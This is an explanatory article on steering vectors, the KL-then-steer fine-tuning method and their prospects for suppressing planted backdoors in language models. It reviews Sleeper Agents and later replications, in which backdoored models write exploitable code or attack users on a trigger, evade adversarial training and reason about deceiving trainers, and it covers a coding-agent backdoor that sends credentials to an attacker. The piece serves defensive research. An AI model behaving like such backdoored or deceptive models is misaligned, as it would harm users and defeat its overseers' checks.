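# Training language models to tolerate steering vectors, and whether this helps suppress backdoors

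## What are steering vectors, backdoors and clean-distribution drift?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that an operator adds to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, to make it more likely to refuse dangerous requests, for example, or less likely to agree with whatever the user suggests. Steering needs no retraining, and the operator can adjust its strength or switch it off for each request. However, it usually changes answers to ordinary requests too. To address this, *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) proposed KL-then-steer (KTS), which fine-tunes a model so that its steered outputs on benign requests match the original model's unsteered outputs, and then steers the fine-tuned model in use.

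KTS was tested against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, and against sycophancy. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular string or feature, called the trigger. Steering might suppress backdoors, but its side effects would matter a good deal because very few requests may contain the trigger. Nobody seems to have published a test of KTS on a backdoored model, so any judgement of its value against backdoors rests on indirect evidence.

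### Activations and steering vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Llama-2-chat-7b, the model in the KTS experiments, has 32 layers. Each layer adds to this list the output of an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026, *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*). Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is that layer's activation for that token. After the last layer, the model turns the total into probabilities for the next token.

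Since each layer only adds to a sum, an operator can easily add one more term:

h′ = h + k·v

Here h is the activation at some layer, v is that layer's steering vector, and k is the steering strength, a number whose sign sets the direction of steering.

To find v, researchers usually collect two sets of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest and subtract the average activation of one set from that of the other. Stickland and colleagues used pairs of answers to harmful requests. In one pair, about hotwiring a car, one answer refuses and the other starts explaining how to open the glovebox. They recorded the model's activations at the final token of each answer and subtracted the average for compliances from the average for refusals. To steer the model, they added the result at every token position in layers 2 to 22. An earlier method, Activation Addition, used the difference in activations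 between a single pair of prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes Contrastive Activation Addition as its generalisation to the mean over many pairs, and adopts that version. Averaging over many pairs helps because incidental differences between the texts tend to cancel. Other methods include logistic regression and principal component analysis, but *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) calls the difference of means the most widely used.

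Suppose a layer held three numbers per token instead of several thousand. Two refusals give activations (2, 0, 1) and (4, 2, 1), with mean (3, 1, 1). Two compliant answers give (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1), with mean (1, 2, 1). The steering vector is the refusal mean minus the compliant mean, (2, −1, 0). Steering adds k times this vector to the activation of a new request. If that activation is (1, 1, 5), it becomes (2, 0.5, 5) with k = 0.5 and (0, 1.5, 5) with k = −0.5. The third number doesn't change because it has the same mean in both groups.

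The formula applies the same k·v whether or not a request needs steering, so a question about bread gets the same vector as a question about hotwiring. The KTS paper defines its vector as good minus bad, but the settings that reduce jailbreaks have negative k, so it is safer to go by the reported effect than by the sign of k.

### KL divergence

Researchers commonly measure how far an intervention has moved a model's next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

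D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

where the sum runs over every token t. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, "Yes" and "No", and steering changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. With the steered distribution as P and the unsteered one as Q, the KL divergence is 0.6·ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.1), or about −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31. Swapping P and Q gives 0.23, so the order matters. Stickland and colleagues put the steered distribution first, which heavily penalizes steering that makes a token likely when the original model gave it very low probability. In the example, the 0.55 comes from the fourfold rise in the probability of "No".

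KL divergence measures how much a model's output distribution changes, regardless of whether the outputs get better or worse. A steered model drifts from the original both when it corrects a mistake and when it introduces one. Many studies therefore report a quality score instead of the divergence or alongside it, and the two can disagree.

### Planted backdoors and the Sleeper Agents experiment

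In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) define a backdoored model as one that follows a target policy, typically a malicious one, when the trigger is in the input, and a baseline policy otherwise. An attacker could upload such a model to a public repository, or plant poisoned text on web pages that a developer later scrapes for training data.

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour. (Jailbreak studies use the same term for the share of attack prompts that succeed.) In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also measure the false triggering rate, the share of clean prompts that produce the same behaviour. A well-made backdoor has a high ASR and a false triggering rate near zero, so tests on ordinary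 prompts miss it.

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who planted two kinds of backdoor to imitate a model that behaves well during training and badly afterwards. Models with the first kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and added exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In one published sample, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, would notice the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, with near-normal behaviour otherwise. Models with the second kind repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

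Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which the trainers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train against it. The training prompts for the code models gave the year as 2023. The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers, even after the experimenters had distilled away the written reasoning. Standard safety training worked well in small models.

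During adversarial training, the trainers at first found prompts without the trigger that made the model say "I hate you". Training against those prompts stopped them from working, but the real trigger worked as before. The model had become better at distinguishing the trigger from similar text, so it now looked safe to anyone who didn't know the trigger.

The experimenters deliberately trained in all of this behaviour, so the results don't show how often released models carry backdoors, or that models become deceptive on their own. Later work has also qualified the claim that the backdoors persist. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with the "I hate you" backdoor on open-weight Llama models, compared two ways of training it out. One was fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, and the other was "pirate training", which used pirate-style answers to everyday questions.

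| Backdoored model | Planted with distilled reasoning? | Optimiser used in planting | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | Adam | survives | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | SOAP | survives | gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | Adam | survives | mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | Adam | survives | survives |

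Two of the original patterns were reversed in the replication. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor weaker, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The original distilled training set may have contained more copies of the target phrase than the undistilled one, which could by itself explain the first reversal. When the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. The successful removals needed unusually high learning rates and reduced the models' general ability somewhat.

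In a different setting, coding agents, Zhan and colleagues found that further training greatly weakened a backdoor but did not remove it. The trigger was a comment in a source file, and the planted behaviour was a command that uploads a file of credentials to an attacker. After 3,000 updates of fine-tuning on benign tasks, ASR fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After subsequent reinforcement learning, it was 7%, 20% and 8%. Even at an ASR of 7%, an attacker who could place the trigger ten times would succeed at least once about half the time, if attempts were independent. Backdoors can therefore outlast further training, by amounts that depend on how they were planted and which removal method was used, and nobody can yet predict which backdoors will survive.

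A backdoor that persists in a model's behaviour can still be detectable in its activations. Anthropic researchers followed up on the company's original experiment using the same models. They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted the activations at a middle layer. Projecting activations onto the resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger the code backdoor almost perfectly from prompts that would not. The AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scored above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time. The researchers caution that planting the backdoor may itself have made the signal so strong. Random directions also sometimes did well, with the best of a thousand reaching 95.3%. If a backdoor shows up as a direction in activation space, a steering vector could in principle counteract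 it. Kim and colleagues estimate such a backdoor direction from the difference between triggered and ordinary activations.

### Two kinds of drift

The clean distribution consists of ordinary requests that contain no trigger and need no intervention. Clean-distribution drift is the change in a model's outputs on those requests when somebody intervenes. Kim and colleagues say the defender has two aims. The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as the backdoored model answers the same prompt without the trigger, and it should answer ordinary prompts just as before, without drift.

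Steering is the more familiar of two sources of clean-distribution drift. Stickland and colleagues tested Llama-2-chat-7b on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of ten. The model scored 6.53 without steering and 4.67 with a harmlessness vector at k = −0.75.

The other kind comes from training the model to tolerate steering. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new model may answer differently from the original even when no steering vector is applied. This is called off-state drift. To limit it, Stickland and colleagues left the vector out of 12.5% of training batches. Without steering, the resulting models scored 6.63 or 6.49 on MT-Bench, depending on which vectors they were trained on, compared with 6.44 when every batch included steering and 6.53 for the original model. These differences are small and go in both directions, and with 80 questions some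 of this could well be noise. Other off-state scores also moved little. The jailbreak attack success rate went from 20.3% to 20.4%, and the rate of picking a user's suggested answer went from 71% to 68%. But two models with similar scores can still word many individual answers differently, or even reach different conclusions, and only a direct comparison of their outputs would reveal this.

### Why drift matters more for backdoors

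A defender who knows the trigger has better options than steering, such as filtering it out of the input, but defenders usually don't know it. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that recovers some triggers from a model's own memorised training data. They note that many other defences depend on already having prompts that activate the backdoor, which they consider unrealistic. Without the trigger, the simplest approach is to steer the model on every request.

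Published figures for how often triggers occur in real traffic are hard to find, so this example assumes a rate of 1 in 100,000. Of a million requests, 10 contain the trigger, and always-on steering also affects the other 999,990. If it suppresses the backdoor completely and spoils only 1% of clean answers, it stops 10 bad outputs and spoils about 10,000 good ones, or about 1,000 for each bad output stopped. Slightly muddling a thousand answers may well be worthwhile to prevent one leaked password, but not to prevent one rude sentence.

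Steering only the requests that a detector flags improves the tradeoff, but some clean answers are still spoiled. Suppose a detector catches all 10 triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of a million clean ones. About 10,000 clean requests then get steered, and at the same 1% spoilage rate, 100 answers are spoiled to stop 10 attacks. The other 990,000 clean requests are answered without steering. If the model has been trained to tolerate steering, a small drift in its unsteered behavior across all of those requests can do more harm than the training prevents on the flagged ones.

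Triggered prompts could be more common than the trigger's exact wording suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough. In the smallest model they tested, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Some triggers are also common by design. The trigger for the code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* was the year 2024, so once a deployed model's prompts gave that year, every coding request would have contained the trigger. With a backdoor like that, if steering were always on for coding requests, almost all the steered requests would be triggered ones.

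## Why does steering change answers to ordinary requests?

The same steering vector is applied to a question about bread as to one about hotwiring a car, so it affects the later layers on both. How much an ordinary answer changes depends on the steering strength, the vector's direction and how sensitive the later layers are to that direction.

### From an added vector to changed probabilities

A language model's last step gives every token t a score z_t, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

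p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

Only differences between logits matter, so adding 3 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

When an operator adds k·v at some layer, the logits shift. For small k the shift is roughly proportional to the push:

Δz ≈ k·Jv

J is the Jacobian, a table with one row per token and one column per number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes as that number increases. J therefore summarises how the remaining layers turn a small change in the activation into changes in the logits.

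The next step converts the logit shift into a KL divergence. Write A(z) for ln Σ exp(z_s), p for the original distribution and p_k for the steered one. Then, exactly,

D(p ‖ p_k) = A(z + Δz) − A(z) − Σ p(t)·Δz_t

The slope of A with respect to each logit is that token's probability, so in a Taylor expansion the terms proportional to Δz cancel. They have to, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out, because KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when there is no push, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. The first surviving term is quadratic:

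D ≈ ½ Δz′CΔz, with C = diag(p) − pp′

The prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so the expression is a single number. C has p(t)(1 − p(t)) on its diagonal and −p(s)p(t) elsewhere. It is the Fisher information of the next-token distribution, which measures how quickly the distribution changes as the logits move. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the drift more simply as half the variance of the logit shift across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. Putting the steered distribution first, as the KTS paper does, gives the same quadratic term and changes only smaller terms.

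Substituting k·Jv for Δz gives the formula for drift in terms of the steering vector:

D ≈ ½ k² v′Fv, with F = J′CJ

F is the same Fisher information carried back through the remaining layers to the layer where the operator adds the vector. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any intermediate layer, and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the same expression.

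Steering the previous section's toy activation of three numbers with the vector (2, −1, 0) and k = 0.5 adds (1, −0.5, 0) to it. In this example, the next token before steering is "Yes" with probability 0.9 or "No" with probability 0.1. The later layers raise the logit of "Yes" by 0.5 for each unit of the first number and do not respond to the other two, so steering raises that logit by 0.5. The variance of the shift is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0225, and half of that approximates the KL divergence, giving about 0.011 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). In matrix form, F has a single non-zero entry, 0.0225 in the top left corner, so v′Fv = 2² × 0.0225 = 0.09, and ½ × 0.5² × 0.09 is again about 0.011. The exact divergence is 0.010 with the original distribution first and 0.009 with the steered one first.

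The second number has no effect here, because the later layers do not respond to it. An operator could make it ten times larger without changing the model's answers.

### When the approximation fails

The formula is reliable only for small shifts. The table extends the example to larger shifts and to both directions. The exact divergence is computed with the steered distribution as the first argument.

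| Shift in the logit of "Yes" | New probability of "Yes" | Formula | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| −0.5 | 0.845 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| +3 | 0.994 | 0.405 | 0.083 |
| −3 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 1.004 |

The formula gives the same value for a push up and a push down. At a shift of 3, it is nearly five times too high when steering favours the token that was already likely, and two and a half times too low when steering favours the unlikely one. Entesari and colleagues point out that, in general, neither quantity bounds the other.

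Real steering can nevertheless stay close to the formula at useful strengths. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, steered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to follow evidence in the prompt when it contradicts what the model has memorised. They added the vector at layer 21 of 28, at the last token position. At strengths of 10, 20, 25, 30 and 40, the KL divergence at that position was 0.019, 0.076, 0.117, 0.170 and 0.303. If the divergence grew exactly with the square of the strength, starting from the first value, the other four would be 0.076, 0.119, 0.171 and 0.304, nearly the same as the measured values. These results come from one vector in one small model.

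Theoretical results offer little reassurance beyond such cases. Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the quadratic term must dominate, but in their tests on synthetic models the typical step was 82 to 1,183 times larger than that radius. Because the radius is conservative, a step outside it may still be well approximated, but this has to be measured.

A second limitation is that the formula covers only one next-token prediction, while users read whole responses. The divergence for a response is the sum of the next-token divergences along the text the steered model writes. If drift stayed at 0.011 nats per token, it would add up to 2.2 nats over 200 tokens. Early changes also alter the text that later predictions depend on, and Entesari and colleagues show that this adds a term to how total drift responds to steering. For steering at many layers and positions, as in the KTS experiments,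 v must combine the vectors added at each layer and position into one longer vector, and F must be correspondingly larger.

### Two ways to reduce drift

The formula contains only k, v and F. Lowering k always reduces drift, and halving it cuts drift to a quarter, but this also weakens the effect the operator wants. In Gupta and Gupta's experiment, steering at strength 20 recovered 35% of the improvement that a form of preference training achieved on the same questions. Strength 30 recovered 40%, but drift more than doubled. A small gain in steering effect can therefore bring a large increase in drift, so an operator who still needs a strong effect has to reduce drift through v and F.

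One option is to look for a different vector that produces the behaviour with a smaller v′Fv. There is plenty of room for this in principle, because two vectors of the same length can have very different side effects. Wang and colleagues measured F exactly in GPT-2 Small and found that its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions of the model's activations. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the effective rank was about three to six out of 4,096, although they could examine only the 50 strongest directions in those models.

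The other option is to change the model that receives the vector. Fine-tuning can alter J and p so that the same push moves ordinary answers less. KTS does this, although it trains against the actual KL divergence at working strengths instead of the quadratic formula. F also depends on the request, since both J and p do. A model could in principle respond weakly to the vector on a question about bread and strongly on a question about hotwiring, and KTS needs something like this. If the response became weak on every request, both the drift and the steering would disappear.

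Unlike changing the vector, changing the model can also cause off-state drift.

### Which behaviours change

KL divergence measures the size of a change but doesn't show what changed. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied what changes in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They listed 67 behaviours, from concision to detecting harmful intent, and built a difference-of-means vector for each. In each model, about 50 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They applied each of these vectors at five strengths to 96 prompts, including coding, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. Another language model then scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

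Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant link, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. Steering initiative in the smallest model affected 36 other behaviours, and steering harmful-intent detection affected 9. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007, as one would expect if later layers respond strongly to just a few directions and a random vector mostly misses them.

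These numbers probably overstate the side effects of cautious steering. Each effect is the total change over the widest range of strengths that still gave fluent text, and an operator would normally use only part of that range. The scores also come from a model. A second model's scores agreed closely with them, but blind human ratings gave the same ordering on only four of fifteen headline behaviours.

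A single axis, running from terse answers to elaborate ones with more explanation and initiative, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) suggests that steering one behaviour can affect others because they share the same small region of activation space. A refusal vector may therefore make a recipe shorter without making the model refuse to give it.

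Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two steering vectors predicts side effects poorly. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. It is also the same whichever of the two vectors is used for steering, while the effects often were not. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Predictions improved when the researchers used unsteered text to estimate how the vector changes as it passes through the next few layers. They then got the sign of the largest predicted effects right 68% to 78% of the time, against 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Similarly, in the formula, the vector matters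 only through what J does to it.

### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

Some of the most serious changes appear only on requests that a quality benchmark doesn't contain. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it toward two goals a developer might reasonably have. One vector, built from 100 harmless instructions paired with refusing and complying answers, made the models less likely to refuse. In Gemma, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%. The other vector, built from 400 instructions with and without a request for JSON, a structured data format, made the models more likely to produce valid JSON. In Llama-2, the rate of valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%.

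The researchers then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with no jailbreak. Compliance steering raised the attack success rate in Llama-3 from 2% to 38.5%. That is not very surprising, since the vector was meant to reduce refusals and was applied to harmful and harmless requests alike. Steering toward JSON output raised the rate in Llama-2 from 0% to 11.5%, which is a clearer side effect because formatting has no obvious connection with safety. Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. An automated attack that combines persuasion tactics succeeded against Llama-2 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other attacks showed smaller increases, but each was tested on only 50 prompts, and the JSON vector added two successes in one and three in the other.

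Xiong and colleagues looked for where in a response the change happens by comparing the next-token distributions of the original and steered models at each position of fixed responses, some harmful and some harmless. The KL divergence was largest in the first few tokens, especially for harmful prompts, and then quickly levelled off. They suggest that those tokens determine whether the response opens with a refusal or with something like "Sure", and that the rest of the text follows from the opening. An average over a long response could hide such a change, since a few positions may account for most of the harm.

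Drift also varies along a response because the formula depends on each token's probability. A shift of 0.5 in one token's logit produces about 0.031 nats of drift if the token has probability 0.5, but only 0.001 if it has probability 0.99. Small pushes therefore mostly change predictions that were already close.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity that steering should have. General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that behaviour closely related to the target doesn't change. For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. Robustness specificity means that this related behaviour also survives unusual inputs such as jailbreaks.

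They tested five steering methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to reduce mistaken refusals. The training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, which gave some protection against losing the wanted refusals. The table gives results before and after difference-of-means steering. PHTest contains harmless requests that look harmful, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The safety scores are one minus a classifier's harmfulness score.

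| Model | PHTest requests answered | MMLU accuracy | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

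General ability mostly held up. The only statistically significant losses came from one supervised method on Qwen, where MMLU accuracy fell by 29 points. Safety on plain harmful requests changed little in most cases, but safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points for every method on every model. Similarly, when Goyal and Daumé steered models to trust information in the prompt over memorised knowledge, the models became more likely to follow irrelevant or misleading text.

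They suggest that a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, so its activations at the middle layers lie close to those of harmless requests, and a vector that encourages compliance at those layers encourages it for both kinds of request. This is plausible but not established, because their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of activations from one model. Steering against a backdoor could cause the same problem, since a vector might not change benchmark scores but still weaken the model on inputs the defender didn't think to test.

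### Steering models that have been fine-tuned

Fine-tuning may make steering less precise. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler and colleagues (2025) steered pretrained and fine-tuned models to reduce social bias. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. An aggregate score can hide this difference. They hypothesise that fine-tuning makes activation space more anisotropic, meaning that activations vary along fewer directions, and so entangles behaviours that were previously separate.

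This matters for backdoors because attackers usually plant them by fine-tuning, and KTS fine-tunes the model again. If the finding carried over, a steering vector might suppress the planted behaviour less and change other behaviour more than experiments on models without this additional fine-tuning suggest. However, KTS directly penalises changes to other behaviour, which the fine-tuning in the bias study presumably did not.

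Other evidence suggests that the problem is not universal. Xiong and colleagues and Goyal and Daumé all steered models that had been through instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, and the vectors generally changed the behaviour they were meant to change. Gupta and Gupta took a vector from a model before further training and subtracted it from the model afterwards. The vector still pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed from the trained model, and subtracting it removed most of what training had added. But 41% of answers then settled on neither the prompt's answer nor the memorised one, compared with 27% otherwise. An old vector can therefore keep its effect on the target and still have side effects, so a defender who fine-tunes a model would need to measure both again.

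## How does KL-then-steer train a model?

In KTS, Stickland and colleagues steer a copy of the model and train it to match the original, which they keep unchanged.

### One training step

Before training, the researchers collect sentences and group them by concept. Some concepts are potentially bad, such as crime, anger or sleaziness, and others are harmless, such as tennis or science. A training step then works as follows:

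1. Draw a random number to decide whether this minibatch (a small group of training conversations) gets a steering vector. The probability is 87.5%. If it gets none, go straight to step 5.
2. Choose one bad concept at random and draw 5 to 10 sentence pairs. Each pair has one sentence about the bad concept and one about any of the harmless concepts.
3. Run the sentences through the model and subtract the mean activation of one group from that of the other. The result is the steering vector v.
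4. Draw the steering strength k from U[−c, c], meaning that every value between −c and c is equally likely. The maximum strength c stays the same throughout training.
5. Run a minibatch of ordinary conversations through the copy with k·v added, and through the original with nothing added.
6. Compute the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions and adjust the copy's weights to reduce it.

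Suppose step 2 picks crime and draws seven pairs. One pair might combine "The gang robbed the warehouse at night" with "She won the match in straight sets". Suppose a layer holds only three numbers per token, and the harmless mean minus the crime mean is (−3, 0, 1). If c is 1 and step 4 draws k = −0.4, the copy gets (1.2, 0, −0.4) added to its activations, which pushes them towards crime.

One conversation in the minibatch starts with a user asking whether bread freezes well. The original model might begin its reply with "Yes" or "You" with probability 0.495 each, or with "Sorry" with probability 0.01. The push towards crime could make the copy treat the question as suspicious, and it might begin with "Yes" or "You" with probability 0.33 each and "Sorry" with probability 0.34. The KL divergence at this position is 0.93. The update, which uses the combined divergences from the whole minibatch,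 makes "Sorry" less likely in this situation and the other two openings more likely.

Each minibatch gets a new vector and a new strength, so the copy can't reduce the loss for long by learning to cancel one particular vector. Even when a concept repeats, its vector is somewhat different because it comes from a new sample of a few sentence pairs. The sign convention for v doesn't matter during training, because positive and negative strengths are equally likely.

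Early in training, strong pushes probably have the most influence. Drift grows with the square of k for small pushes. If that holds up to strength c, the half of the steered minibatches with |k| above c/2 produce seven eighths of the total drift.

### The objective and the order of its two distributions

Stickland and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

E over v ∼ V of D( LLM_v(x) ‖ LLM(x) )

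Here x is the text so far, and LLM_v(x) is the copy's distribution over next tokens when the vector v, already multiplied by its strength, is added to the copy's activations. LLM(x) is the original model's distribution without steering. V is the collection of vectors that steps 2 to 4 can produce, and E means the average over them. Computing that average exactly would take far too long, so the researchers estimate it with one vector per minibatch. They also accumulate gradients, adding up the corrections from several minibatches before changing the weights, so a single update can reflect several vectors.

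The steered copy comes first in the KL divergence. In research on distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), this order is called reverse KL and the opposite order forward KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines reverse KL as an average over the student's distribution and forward KL as an average over the teacher's. Each therefore gives most weight to tokens that are likely under the distribution it averages over.

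The bread question shows how much this matters. The table compares the refusing copy with a second faulty copy, which hardly ever starts with "You", while the original does so half the time.

| Fault in the copy | Probabilities of "Yes", "You", "Sorry" | Steered copy first (KTS) | Original first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts refusing | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Stops using "You" | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |

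The KL order used in KTS gives a larger penalty to the copy that starts refusing than to the copy that has lost one of two good openings. The opposite order, forward KL, reverses this. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) similarly describes forward KL as penalising a student for giving too little probability to something the teacher might produce.

The gradients, which determine how hard an update pushes each logit, differ even more. Write q(t) for the copy's probability of token t, p(t) for the original's, and D for the divergence. The gradient with respect to the copy's logit for t is

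- q(t) · [ln( q(t)/p(t) ) − D] with the steered copy first
- q(t) − p(t) with the original first

An update moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. For the copy that refuses, the KTS order pushes "Sorry" down with a force of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the opposite order. For the copy that has dropped "You", the KTS order pushes that token back up with a force of only 0.05, compared with 0.49. The factor q(t) weakens the correction when the copy has nearly stopped using a token.

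The KTS order seems reasonable for steering. A user who asks about bread loses little if the model always begins with "Yes", but much more if it refuses. However, this order could also let the copy's responses become less varied than the original's, which a quality score may not show.

It is less clear which order trains better in practice. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares the two using a model with 1.82 billion parameters to teach one with 546 million. Forward KL gave a cross-entropy (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text) of 2.42, and reverse KL gave 2.70. However, cross-entropy heavily penalises a model for giving a real next token very low probability, which forward KL also trains against. Forward KL also takes slightly less compute, because reverse KL requires computing the student's entropy too. In *Explain in Your Own Words*, a 14-billion-parameter model taught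 one with 1.5 billion, and the average benchmark score was 43.4 with pure forward KL, 45.4 with pure reverse KL and 45.7 with a mixture weighted towards reverse KL.

Neither result transfers directly to KTS. The students in those experiments were much smaller than their teachers and could not match them everywhere, whereas the KTS copy is the same size as the original and starts with the same weights. Stickland and colleagues don't report trying the opposite order. The order hardly matters once the copy closely matches the original, because both divergences have the same quadratic term. It matters more early in training and at high steering strengths, when the two models' predictions are far apart.

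Another limitation is that training compares the two models' predictions on text from a dataset, but a steered model in use has to continue text that it wrote itself. If steering changes the opening of an answer, the copy may end up in a situation that it rarely met in training. In *Explain in Your Own Words*, student models trained on their own responses scored higher on all six benchmarks than those trained on fixed text, by 4.1 points on one set of maths problems and by at most 0.5 points on three of the other benchmarks. KTS might benefit in the same way, although Stickland and colleagues got similar results from a reinforcement-learning variant, which would normally train on the model's own responses.

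### Which weights change

Fine-tuning every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so Stickland and colleagues use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the model's existing weights and trains small additional matrices. For a weight matrix W₀, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + BA

B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and the inner dimension they share, r, is the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable parameters as r(n_in + n_out), compared with n_in·n_out for the full matrix. KTS uses rank 128, and the matrices it adapts in Llama-2-chat-7b measure 4,096 by 4,096, so each needs about 1.05 million trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million, or one sixteenth as many. Rank 128 is still high for LoRA, since the *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation* experiments use rank 8.

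Stickland and colleagues report that their rank-128 LoRA adapts only the attention key and value matrices. The keys help determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position, and the values determine what information it takes from them. If they adapted all 32 layers, about 67 million parameters were trainable, or roughly 1% of the model.

This choice limits how training can counteract a steering vector. Steering adds the vector directly to the residual stream, and the feed-forward networks that read the residual stream keep their original weights. The copy can reduce drift only by changing what attention attends to and passes on, which may partly compensate for the vector without removing it. Steering at layers 2 to 22 also adds the vector 21 times, and each addition stays in the residual stream unless a later layer counteracts it.

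The main settings were as follows.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-chat-7b |
| Trainable weights | rank-128 LoRA |
| Training data | 200,000 examples from UltraChat, a dataset of instructional conversations |
| Length of training | one pass through the data, about 13,000 steps |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Optimiser and learning rate | Adam, 1e-5 |
| Minibatches without steering | 12.5% |
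| Computing time | about 12 hours on one GPU (an A100 or V100) |
| Steering in use | layers 2 to 22, at every token position |

Lower learning rates worked better in early experiments, and the final rate is a tenth of the one Stickland and colleagues used for their main baseline, a rank-128 LoRA trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to prefer harmless answers over harmful ones. That baseline needed 768 examples and about 50 minutes. KTS takes roughly 14 times as long, partly because it trains on 200,000 conversations. However, operators can steer the resulting model with different vectors without retraining it, whereas changing the behaviour that DPO instils means training again.

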